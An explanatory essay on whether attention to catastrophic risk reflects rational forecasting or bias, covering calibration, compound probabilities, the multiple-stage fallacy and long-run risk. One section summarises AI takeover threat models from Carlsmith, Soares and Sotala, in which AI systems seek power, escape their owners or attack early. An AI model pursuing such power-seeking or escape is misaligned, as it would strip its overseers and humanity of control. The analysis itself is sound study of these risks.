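# Is Greater Attention to Risk a Rational Response to the Future or a Bias of Forecasters?

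## What is in dispute: attention to risk, belief about risk, and calibration

People who study the long-run future of humanity tend to spend more effort on what could go wrong than on what could go right, and some of them think disaster is likely. Asymmetric attention means spending more thought, time or money on possible bad outcomes than on equally likely good ones. A pessimistic forecast gives a bad outcome a high probability. Philosophers, psychologists and forecasters disagree about whether these habits are a reasonable response to the facts or a product of how people process memories, news and stories.

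A bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker illustrates the disagreement. Their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), lists dangers from biotechnology that both men accept as real. In 2011 two research groups found it surprisingly easy to make the H5N1 influenza virus more virulent and more transmissible. In 2018 a team in Edmonton reported that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could do the same with smallpox. Many hundreds of laboratories study dangerous pathogens, the equipment is small and has innocent uses, and no government can enforce its rules worldwide.

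Rees, who had worried about such disasters since 2002, bet that bioterror or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker took the other side in 2017, with a $400 stake and the winnings going to charity. He thought the scenario was much easier to imagine than to carry out, because few people want senseless destruction, fewer still have the skill to engineer a superbug, and complicated plots tend to fail through mishap, incompetence or betrayal.

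Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so its outcome depended on where the virus came from, and in January 2021 the two men postponed settling it. They later let a question on the forecasting site Metaculus decide. Pinker won, but he concedes in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that his win does not resolve the scientific question. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, still describes a laboratory origin as plausible but unproven. Even an undisputed result would have been weak evidence of who had judged the odds better. If Rees had put the chance at 60% and Pinker at 10%, either outcome would have been compatible with both estimates.

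### Attention, belief and warning

Part of the trouble is that the word "pessimist" covers people who pay a lot of attention to dangers, people who think the dangers are probable, and people who warn about them loudly. The same person often does all three, but can do any one without the others.

A fire inspector thinks about fire all day but believes most of the houses he inspects will never burn. His attention is reasonable, because a missed fault can kill someone and a needless check takes only a few minutes. He could also estimate every probability correctly and still misdirect his attention, for instance by rechecking the same well-wired house every morning and neglecting the rest.

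A belief about risk can be right or wrong even when a person pays the risk little attention. A hospice doctor who expects most of her patients to die within months makes a pessimistic but correct forecast. A homeowner who supposes, when asked, that half of all houses burn down is badly mistaken, even if he never otherwise thinks about fire and has no smoke alarm.

Suppose the inspector tells a landlord that the building is going to burn, though he privately puts the chance at one in fifty. He may think that a landlord who hears "one in fifty" will do nothing. Exaggerating could work once but be a poor policy over twenty years, if landlords learn to ignore him. In either case, an outsider who takes the warning as a report of the inspector's belief will misjudge him.

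*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) is an early survey of threats that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Its author, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, thinks it misguided to put the probability of such a disaster below 25%. He adds that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at about 1%, because so much is at stake. Finding the 25% figure absurd is therefore not by itself a reason to stop paying attention to the risk.

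Some writers try to infer belief from behaviour. In *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, the journalist Bailey guessed that US spending on defences against bioterrorism implied a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of an attack that kills 100 million Americans. He objected that Posner, the judge whose warnings he was reviewing, had offered no probability of his own. Readers could therefore see that Posner was worried but had no stated belief to check.

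In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Caplan (2026) applies a similar test to people who expect artificial intelligence to destroy humanity. He paid one of them, Greg Colburn, $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, unless the world ends before 2030. Caplan complains that he has never met such a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. The test is weaker than he suggests. If we ignore interest and the pleasure of spending early, Colburn breaks even only if he puts the chance of the end at 50%. Somebody who put it at 10%, which is still alarming, would expect to repay $450 for the $250 and ought to refuse. So a reluctance to borrow is evidence against near-certainty of doom, but it is very little evidence about whether someone puts the chance at 10%.

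Rees and Pinker also disagree less once we separate attention to risk from belief about risk. Rees remarks that even one successful plot is too many if the damage spreads around the globe, which is a reason for attention. Pinker remarks that people see pessimists as serious and responsible and optimists as complacent and naive, which might explain why warnings are so loud. Neither remark bears directly on how probable such a catastrophe is. Both accept that it is unlikely but not astronomically unlikely, and they still disagree about how unlikely.

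### Two accounts of where pessimism comes from

Defenders of pessimistic forecasts point to how disasters happen. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes human extinction in the next century as a disjunctive event, meaning one that happens if at least one of several conditions holds. Any of a long list of dangers would be enough, including one that nobody has foreseen. A conjunctive event happens only if all of several conditions hold. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the launch of a new product as a typical conjunctive event, since each step has to succeed, and the breakdown of a nuclear reactor as a disjunctive one, since a single failed component can cause it. If a good future depends on every step succeeding, while a single failure is enough to cause a bad one, some pessimism follows from the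 structure of events.

Other defenders argue from the consequences of error. Rees compares the world to financial markets, where one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains. Someone who accepts this comparison has reason to pay more attention to risks than to gains, even if they think disaster is unlikely.

Sceptics instead explain attention to risk by how forecasters think, mainly by availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman describe people who assess an expedition by imagining difficulties that its members could not cope with. If they picture enough difficulties vividly, the expedition looks exceedingly dangerous, although how easily people imagine disasters need not reflect how often disasters occur. Pinker adds that commentators take their picture of the world from the news, which is far from a random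 sample of the day's events, and that past predictions of doom have proved false. He cites the "Y2K bug", a computer fault that some people expected to end civilisation at the turn of the millennium.

A liking for stories may bias forecasts in a similar way, but the direction of the bias is less obvious than sceptics might hope. Bostrom suspects a "good-story bias", in which films and novels make dramatic futures feel realistic. He points out that hardly any film shows humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, because it would be dull. He thinks correcting for the bias should shift probability towards dull disasters and might even raise the total risk. Tversky and Kahneman likewise note that people may grossly underestimate a risk when its dangers are hard to conceive of. So a sceptic has to show that imagination pushes these particular forecasts upwards, not just that forecasters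 rely on it.

Both accounts can be partly true, because a belief can be accurate whatever caused it. A person might fear asteroids only because of a film and still, by luck, estimate the probability of a strike correctly. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novel about an asteroid strike. A reviewer may fairly call the book apocalyptic and a symptom of its author's anxieties, but anyone who wants to know the annual probability of a strike has to study astronomy and the historical record.

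A valid argument can also start from inflated numbers. Suppose there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 1% chance. The chance of disaster by at least one of them is just under 10%. If the true figure for each route is 0.1%, the same reasoning gives about 1%. In *Exaggerating the risks*, a critic makes this kind of objection to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural pandemics lead to existential catastrophe by 2100. The critic thinks Ord should give readers a solid argument for the figure, and doubts that anyone believes 10,000 re-runs of Covid-19 would yield even one such catastrophe. This thought experiment seems weaker than the demand for an argument, because Ord's figure covers every natural pandemic of the century, including any that are much deadlier than Covid-19. The demand is still fair, and pointing out that extinction could happen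 in any of several ways does not meet it.

### Probabilities and how to check them

Nobody can re-run the century and count the disasters, so a probability here has to mean a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects something to happen. As Tversky and Kahneman explain, decision theorists define it by the bets an idealised person would accept. Someone willing to give at most 9 to 1 odds that an event will not happen assigns it a probability of 10%. This definition works for events that happen once or never, and it allows two people to hold different probabilities without either contradicting himself. Consistent beliefs can still be wrong, however. A gambler who thinks that tails is "due" after a run of heads may be consistent, but he is mistaken about how coins behave.

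Many arguments about catastrophe combine several probabilities, which requires conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose that each house in a town has a 1 in 300 chance of catching fire this year. If two houses are at opposite ends of the town, news that one has burned should hardly change our estimate for the other. Two events are independent when learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. If the fires are independent, we can multiply their probabilities, so the chance that both houses burn is 1 in 90,000. But if the two houses share a wall, and a fire in one gives the other a 1 in 10 chance of burning, the chance that both burn is 1 in 3,000, which is thirty times higher. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence can be wrong by that much even if the estimate for each house is correct.

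The base rate of an event is how often events of its kind have happened in the past. People readily neglect base rates. Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment in which subjects learned that a group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or the reverse, and then read a sketch of one member that gave no clue to his profession. They put the chance that he was an engineer at 50% in both cases, when the right answers were 70% and 30%. For catastrophes, choosing which kind of event to count is a harder problem than neglect. Pinker argues that if an extreme and specific category of event has never happened, the odds are against it. Bostrom's later *Existential Risk* gives the standard reply that our species is creating new threats it has no record of surviving, so its long survival so far is weak grounds for confidence.

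Once forecasts start to come true or fail, we can check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Yudkowsky cites two failures of calibration. In one, physicians estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough. They gave the patients they thought most likely to have it an average chance of 88%, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it. In the other, students named dates by which they were 99% sure they would finish an academic project, and only 45% finished in time. Both groups were overconfident, though the physicians overstated the chance of a bad outcome and the students understated it. Overconfidence is therefore different from a directional bias, which is a tendency to err the same way across many forecasts, such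 as always overstating the chance of bad outcomes.

A hypothetical example shows how to look for a directional bias. A forecaster considers ten possible bad outcomes, gives five of them a probability of 20% and the other five a probability of 80%, and waits to see which ones happen.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Outcomes that happened | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
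| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 2.00 |

To draw her calibration curve, we plot the stated probability along the horizontal axis and the observed frequency up the vertical one. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Her 20% forecasts lie on the diagonal and her 80% forecasts lie well below it, because those outcomes happened only 40% of the time. When all the forecasts concern bad outcomes, points below the diagonal indicate too much pessimism and points above it too little. (Ten forecasts are too few to tell bias from luck, and a real test needs many more.)

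The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, condenses the record into one number. For each forecast we subtract the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability $p$, square the difference, and take the average:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

An 80% forecast adds 0.04 to the sum of squared errors if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The forecaster's sum over ten forecasts is 2.80, so her average score is 0.28, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. Answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21 and been perfectly calibrated, since three of the ten events happened, but it would not have helped anyone tell which three to prepare for.

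However, the score doesn't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low. An optimist could give the same ten probabilities but see three of his five 20% outcomes and four of his five 80% outcomes happen. He would also score 0.28, even though his error is the opposite of hers. Checking whether forecasters overestimate the chance of disaster therefore requires the curve as well as the score.

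Records of many forecasts would support the sceptics if bad outcomes happened clearly less often than forecasters said, and if the same people did not overstate the chance of good outcomes to a similar degree. (If they did, the fault would be overconfidence in general.) The records would support the defenders if bad outcomes happened about as often as forecasters said, or more often. An experiment in which vivid news raises people's estimates would support the sceptics' account of the cause, but it would not show whether the new estimates are too high or the old ones were too low. The argument from costs needs separate treatment, since a perfectly calibrated inspector may still be right to spend his days on fire prevention. Evidence that his precautions cost more than the losses they prevent would count against him.

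Nobody can draw a calibration curve for forecasts of human extinction, because it has not happened and, if it did, no one would be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome. Any test has to use forecasts of smaller disasters and nearer dates, and it is an open question how much a good record on those should increase trust in forecasts of extinction.

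## Arguments from the structure of events

Because there are no past extinctions to count, people often argue from how an extinction would happen. Some argue that disaster could happen in any of several ways, and sceptics reply that any particular disaster requires many things to happen together. Both arguments use the same two formulas.

### Formulas and bounds

Suppose that $n$ independent conditions have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Then

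$$P(\text{all of them hold}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

$$P(\text{at least one holds}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The second formula follows from the first, because at least one condition holds unless every one of them fails.

If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of leading to disaster, the chance of escaping any one of them is 98%, and the chance of escaping all ten is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. The chance of disaster is therefore about 18%. Adding the ten probabilities gives 20%, which is slightly too high because the sum counts more than once the cases in which two or more routes lead to disaster.

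Real dangers are seldom independent, but some limits hold whether they are or not:

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one holds}) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i$$

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i-(n-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all of them hold}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The chance that at least one condition holds is no smaller than the chance of the most likely one and no larger than the sum of the conditions' chances. It equals the sum only if no two conditions can hold together. The chance that all the conditions hold is no larger than the chance of the least likely one and no smaller than 1 minus the sum of each condition's chance of failing.

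For the ten routes, the limits are 2% and 20%. The true figure would be 2% if all ten were consequences of a single war that has a 2% chance of breaking out. Wrongly assuming independence would then overstate the risk about ninefold. The same mistake can be worse when several conditions must all hold. Six conditions with a 50% chance each have a joint probability of 1.6% if they are independent, but it could be anything from zero to 50% if they are not. Compared with independence, positive correlation makes it less likely that at least one event happens and more likely that all of them do.

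### One claim in two forms

"Disaster needs only one thing to go wrong" and "safety needs everything to go right" are the same reason for pessimism, stated in two ways. If any of ten routes leads to disaster, safety means avoiding all ten, and its probability is 1 minus the probability of disaster. The 18% and 82% in the example above are two ways of reporting one calculation.

A good future may require peace, prosperity and just institutions as well as the absence of disaster. Each added requirement makes a good future less probable without making disaster more probable, because the futures it rules out are neither good nor disastrous. Someone who argues from "many things must go right" to "disaster is likely" therefore has to explain why falling short counts as a disaster. This is sometimes possible, since the definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent and drastic loss of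 potential.

Most disasters also have both structures at once. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on an online forum for effective altruists, describes both kinds of model as simplifications and gives the mixed case of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. For example, a dam might burst because a flood comes while the spillway gate is jammed, or because of an earthquake. Suppose the chance of a flood is 20%, the chance of a jammed gate during a flood is 5%, and the chance of a strong enough earthquake is 0.5%. The flood route contributes 1%, and the total is about 1.5%. Fitting a second gate would lower the total by adding a condition to the flood route, while discovering a second fault would raise the estimate by adding another route to failure. We can't judge how dangerous the dam is just by classifying its failure as conjunctive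 or disjunctive.

### Two models of catastrophe from AI

Two writers on artificial intelligence made this dispute explicit, one by listing what has to happen for a catastrophe and the other by listing what has to happen for safety. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asks how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and divides the question into six premises. He limits it to systems that make and carry out plans, accurately represent what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

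| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
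| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith can multiply them without supposing they are independent. The table also shows how the estimate should change as events unfold. On these figures, someone who became certain that people could build the systems and that they would have strong incentives to do so would put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

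Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each added premise lowers the answer. The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this sort could happen even if some premise were false. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as those in which people use AI to gain power.

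To see whether the number of premises mattered, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also recast it as a list of ways things could turn out fine, and got about 95%. He doubts that these checks removed much bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep the versions consistent. Varying the figures in the six premises seems more informative. With low-end and high-end figures, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

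In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. People kept telling him that he seemed to regard catastrophe as a narrow outcome that humanity would somehow reach. He replies that survival is the narrow outcome, because so many things have to go right.

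Some of his conditions concern the state of the world. There has to be a way of using an early AGI that stops anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organisation has to know of it and accept it. That organisation also needs time, which probably means either a lead of several years or unusually cautious competitors. Other conditions are technical. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its discoveries from leaking.

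Soares does not assign probabilities to these conditions, so he did not get his 90% by multiplying such probabilities. He also accepts that the conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably be able to meet others. He says that adding more conditions can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, and cites the American government's response to Covid-19, which included banning private testing and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought.

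His estimate therefore depends mostly on his judgement of how likely humanity is to be competent. Suppose that a competent humanity would have an 80% chance of clearing all the hurdles and an incompetent one would have none. With the same list of hurdles, raising the chance of competence from 10% to 50% lowers the chance of ruin from 92% to 60%. Covid-19 is some evidence about competence, but a government that handles a pandemic badly might still handle a different danger well, so Soares's case would need more than one example.

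His list also has no entry for an AI system that tries to seize power and fails. Carlsmith gives that outcome a 60% chance, even after the systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. He thinks governments might respond to serious accidents with bans, safety standards and international agreements, and notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Reaching 90% with Carlsmith's six premises would require giving each a little over 98% on average. The two men differ in how likely they think particular steps are. Carlsmith's premises can be restated as a disjunctive case for safety, by listing the ways we could be fine, without changing anyone's estimate.

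Other writers have tried to make the case for concern depend less on any one story. In the usual story, as Sotala describes it in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a research group builds an AGI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He agrees with critics that a story this specific has "burdensome details", each of which makes it less probable, so he lists alternatives. An AI might become dangerous by being good at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, without outdoing humans at everything. It might escape, or its owners might release it for profit, on principle or out of desperation. There might be one such system or many.

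Sotala then combines the alternatives into sample scenarios. In one, companies and governments gradually hand over their decisions to AI systems because they benefit from it, until they can't manage without the systems. In another, many fairly weak systems attack early, each reasoning that a more capable rival might otherwise act first.

Each of these scenarios combines five conditions, so it is conjunctive too. If each condition had a 50% chance given the others, each scenario would have about a 3% chance, and Sotala's four scenarios would total at most 12.5%. If each condition had a 20% chance, the total would be at most just over 0.1%. A reader who finds all four scenarios plausible still can't tell which total is closer to the truth.

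But the complaint about burdensome details also has a limit. If there must be either one dangerous AI or several, specifying "several" makes a story less probable without making catastrophe less probable, because the remaining probability belongs to the story with only one. To argue that catastrophe itself is unlikely, a critic has to identify a condition that all the stories depend on. Sotala also counts ten million deaths as a catastrophe, a lower threshold than Carlsmith's, so part of the risk his list adds does not bear on Carlsmith's estimate.

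### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of long chains of premises often cite the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver described six "stages of doom", from the crowded early contest to the party's convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's later admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

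Being wrong once is weak evidence against a 2% forecast, but the stages also implied a later forecast that looks worse. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four, and a 50% chance of passing each of the last two would have given him a 25% chance overall. Prediction markets gave him 75%.

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the error of splitting an outcome into many stages, giving each a probability that is too low, and multiplying until the outcome looks improbable. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) quotes his explanation of why people make this error. They forget to assume that the earlier stages have already happened, or they assume it but change their minds less than they would if they saw those stages happen. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage. They also prefer to assign middling probabilities, so listing more stages lowers their final estimate.

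Kaufman had a personal reason to reply, because Yudkowsky had used one of his posts as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. Kaufman points out that he did use conditional probabilities. For instance, a cryonics company would probably fail if society collapsed, so he estimated only the chance that it would fail if society survived. He had also considered the main alternative to scanning and simulating the brain, which was reviving the frozen body itself, and gave that less than a 0.1% chance. He denies any motive to reach a low figure, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

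He accepts part of the criticism. He agrees that it is hard to fully imagine several surprising things having happened, which he considers a reason to trust such estimates less. His first version also had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, but he had corrected this in the version that Yudkowsky criticized.

Kaufman defends the method in general by saying that listing the steps makes people think about each of them and helps them avoid over-optimistic plans. Businesses use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and he says it works better than guessing the final number. This is a fair example of the method working, but a business can count how many people who reached the checkout went on to pay, and nobody has comparable counts for Carlsmith's premises. Kaufman also says that two examples can't show whether the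 method usually helps or hurts, and asks readers for more. Carlsmith makes the related point that even if multiplying conditional estimates is prone to bias, some other method may be worse.

Later critics mainly blame underestimated correlation between stages. They think neglected alternatives matter less, because the usual premises are close to necessary for the conclusion. Carlsmith's small allowance for catastrophes outside his six premises fits this view. Underestimated correlation is harder to correct. When several stages that a forecaster thought doubtful have all happened, the most likely explanation may be that something is wrong with his overall understanding of the situation. He should then distrust his remaining numbers, even if he can't yet say what is wrong with them.

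Silver's forecast offers a possible example of a shared assumption. Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* says pundits were slow to believe polls that favoured Trump because they were committed to "The Party Decides", the theory that party insiders effectively choose the nominee. If the theory was wrong that year, all six of Silver's stages were easier for Trump to pass than they looked.

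Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there is an 80% chance that insiders control the race, in which case Trump has a 40% chance of passing each stage, and a 20% chance that they do not, in which case he has a 90% chance at each. Any stage considered on its own then has a probability of 50%, just as in Silver's forecast. But the chance of passing all six is

$$0.8 \times 0.4^6 + 0.2 \times 0.9^6 \approx 11\%$$

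which is seven times the figure we get by multiplying six halves. After Trump passes four stages, it is much more likely that the insiders are not in control, and his chance of passing the last two rises to 72%. That is close to what the markets said.

Reluctance to state high probabilities causes a different error, which grows with the number of stages listed. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80% will give a six-stage outcome at most 26%. If he divides each stage in two and keeps the same limit, he will give it at most 7%, although the outcome is the same.

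### Long lists of dangers

The same habit can make disaster look too likely. Suppose there are thirty independent routes to catastrophe, each with a true probability of 0.1%. The total is

$$1-0.999^{30} \approx 3\%$$

Now suppose that a forecaster feels uneasy about such tiny figures and gives each route 1%. His total is

$$1-0.99^{30} \approx 26\%$$

The total of his thirty answers is almost nine times too high, even though none looks alarmist and a reader who checked them one by one might not object to any.

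This reverse fallacy is the multiple-stage fallacy applied to safety. The forecaster makes the same small mistake thirty times, giving humanity a 99% chance of getting past each danger when the true chance is 99.9%. Anyone who objects to Silver's method ought to be equally wary of a case for doom built on many hurdles, each with a modest chance of failure. Soares partly avoids this problem because he doesn't multiply the chances and he allows for correlation, though his readers may multiply them in their heads.

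The error is hard to catch in practice because few people write down thirty numbers and combine them. Usually somebody says the case for disaster is disjunctive, mentions several dangers, and leaves the audience with an impression of high risk. Experiments on how people judge compound events could test whether lists really have this effect.

A forecaster's estimate also depends on how finely he divides the dangers. If he splits one danger with a true probability of 1% into ten versions, and won't give any of them less than 1%, his estimate for that danger rises to about 10%. Overlapping categories can also inflate the total. An AI system that kills people with an engineered virus belongs under both "AI" and "engineered pandemics", so a forecaster who lists both may count it twice. But a list of known dangers leaves out any that nobody has thought of, so a forecaster who removed every duplicate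 could still end up with too low a total.

### Risk that accumulates over time

Each century also gives disaster another chance to happen. If the risk in every century is $r$, the chance of at least one disaster in $t$ centuries is

$$1-(1-r)^t$$

This is the "at least one of" formula again, with centuries in place of routes.

| Risk per century | Over 10 centuries | Over 100 centuries | Over 1,000 centuries |
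|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Any constant risk, however small, makes disaster almost certain over a long enough time. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) calculates that for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk could be no more than about 1.6 in a million per century, though the formula gives about 1.8. Both figures are roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the estimates of 15% to 20% for the present century from several well-known writers and one survey.

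The conclusion depends on the risk staying constant. If it is 20% this century and halves every century after that, the chance of disaster over all future time is only about 35%. So a forecaster who is pessimistic about this century still has to decide whether the danger will last.

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier paper by the philosopher David Thorstad (2022), addresses that question. Thorstad uses "existential risk pessimism" for the view that existential risk this century is very high, say 20%. Many pessimists also believe that we live in a "time of perils", an idea he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which the risk stays high for a few centuries and then, if humanity survives, falls to a low level. Thorstad sees a tension between this belief and the pessimists' reason for thinking the risk is high, which is that new technology has given us the means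 to destroy ourselves. Later technology will be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should keep rising unless something makes people much better at managing it.

Thorstad examines several suggestions about what could make the risk fall so sharply. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Greater international unity, for example, would make governments count the interests of all humans, not just their own citizens. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so for them the stakes would grow at most twentyfold. He thinks the pessimist needs an effect that is orders of magnitude larger.

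The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers what Thorstad considers the best argument. As people become richer, further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of safety measures, and under a range of assumptions it eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that pessimists mostly fear new technology, not consumption. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. He also objects that the model assumes society divides its resources optimally, when each country would prefer to let others pay for safety.

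Settling other planets would protect humanity from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up very little of the total existential risk by the pessimists' own estimates. Ord puts the risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from natural dangers and 1 in 6 from all sources. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive a pathogen or a hostile AI able to kill everyone on Earth.

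These objections weaken particular arguments that the risk will fall, but they don't show that it will stay high. Thorstad also sets aside one further argument, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Even a small chance that the risk falls greatly raises the chance of long-term survival. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for ever, and a 10% chance that it drops at once to 0.01%. Humanity then has about a 10% chance of lasting a hundred centuries, because it would very probably survive them if the risk dropped. Applying the average first-century risk of about 18% to every century would wrongly give almost no chance of lasting that long. That calculation treats the centuries as independent, but whatever makes one of them safe probably makes the next one safe as well.

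Thorstad also draws a conclusion about how much attention the risk deserves, and it is an unexpected one. Assume that every century of human life has the same value, that extinction ends all value, and that the risk never changes. The expected future after this century's risk is then worth

$$\frac{1-r}{r}$$

centuries. That is four centuries at a risk of 20%, and 999 at a risk of 0.1%. If we cut this century's risk by a tenth of its present level, the benefit is a tenth of a century in both cases. The pessimist prevents more deaths from disaster this century, but the people he saves have a shorter future to look forward to. So on these assumptions, believing that the risk is higher gives us no extra reason to reduce it by a given proportion.

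The answer changes if humanity is in a time of perils, a dangerous period followed by much safer centuries. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. The benefit falls to 27 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty, because humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two such centuries but only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. Someone who appeals to the distant future to justify spending on safety today therefore has to be pessimistic about the present and optimistic about later centuries. Thorstad acknowledges that benefits to people alive now can still justify some of the spending.

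A similar effect occurs within a single century, because preventing one kind of catastrophe leaves the risk of others. Thorstad applies this to a published estimate that a large investment in biosecurity would cost between $18 and $50 for each year of life saved. The estimate left out other existential risks. When he adds enough of them to bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because many of the people saved from a pandemic would have no descendants a few centuries later. At a total risk of 1% per century, the cost hardly changes.

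### Using the bounds to test a forecast

The bounds can show that a forecast is inconsistent even when there is no record to compare it with. The probability of catastrophe by any of several routes can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. A forecaster who puts existential catastrophe at 25%, the lowest figure Bostrom thinks reasonable, and traces it to ten routes must therefore give at least one of them 2.5% or more, and we can ask which one and why. If the forecaster would give none of them more than 1%, the total must come down to 10% or less, or the forecaster must name other routes.

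Similarly, a sceptic who puts the probability of Carlsmith's catastrophe below 1%, and accepts that it needs all six premises, must give at least one premise a probability below 47%, assuming the earlier ones are true. She should be able to say which premise, and whether she would still give it such a low probability after watching the earlier ones come true. Both forecasters should also say what their routes or premises have in common, because a single wrong assumption can affect all of them.

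Either of them could pass these tests with invented numbers. Whether 2.5% is a reasonable figure for an engineered pandemic depends on what pathogens can do, how many people could make them, and how many of those people would want to.

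## Arguments from unequal costs of error

Someone who thinks disaster unlikely may still have good reason to spend a lot on preventing it, because failing to prevent a disaster can do far more harm than taking a needless precaution. People often confuse this argument with the claim that disaster is probable.

### When a precaution is worth taking

Suppose that a loss of $L$ will happen with probability $p$, and that a precaution costing $C$ would avert it. Over many such cases, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

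$$pL > C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a precaution costs 1 and the loss it prevents is 100, it is worth taking when the probability of the danger is above 1%, so a 2% danger easily justifies it. Someone who faces fifty such dangers would spend 50 by taking the precaution every time and would lose a total of 100, on average, by never taking it. Yet about 49 of the fifty precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

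A fire inspector who privately puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 50 can reasonably urge the landlord to replace the wiring while believing that the building will probably never burn. If 49 out of 50 such landlords later complain that nothing happened, their experience fits his estimate exactly, and he was still right to recommend the new wiring.

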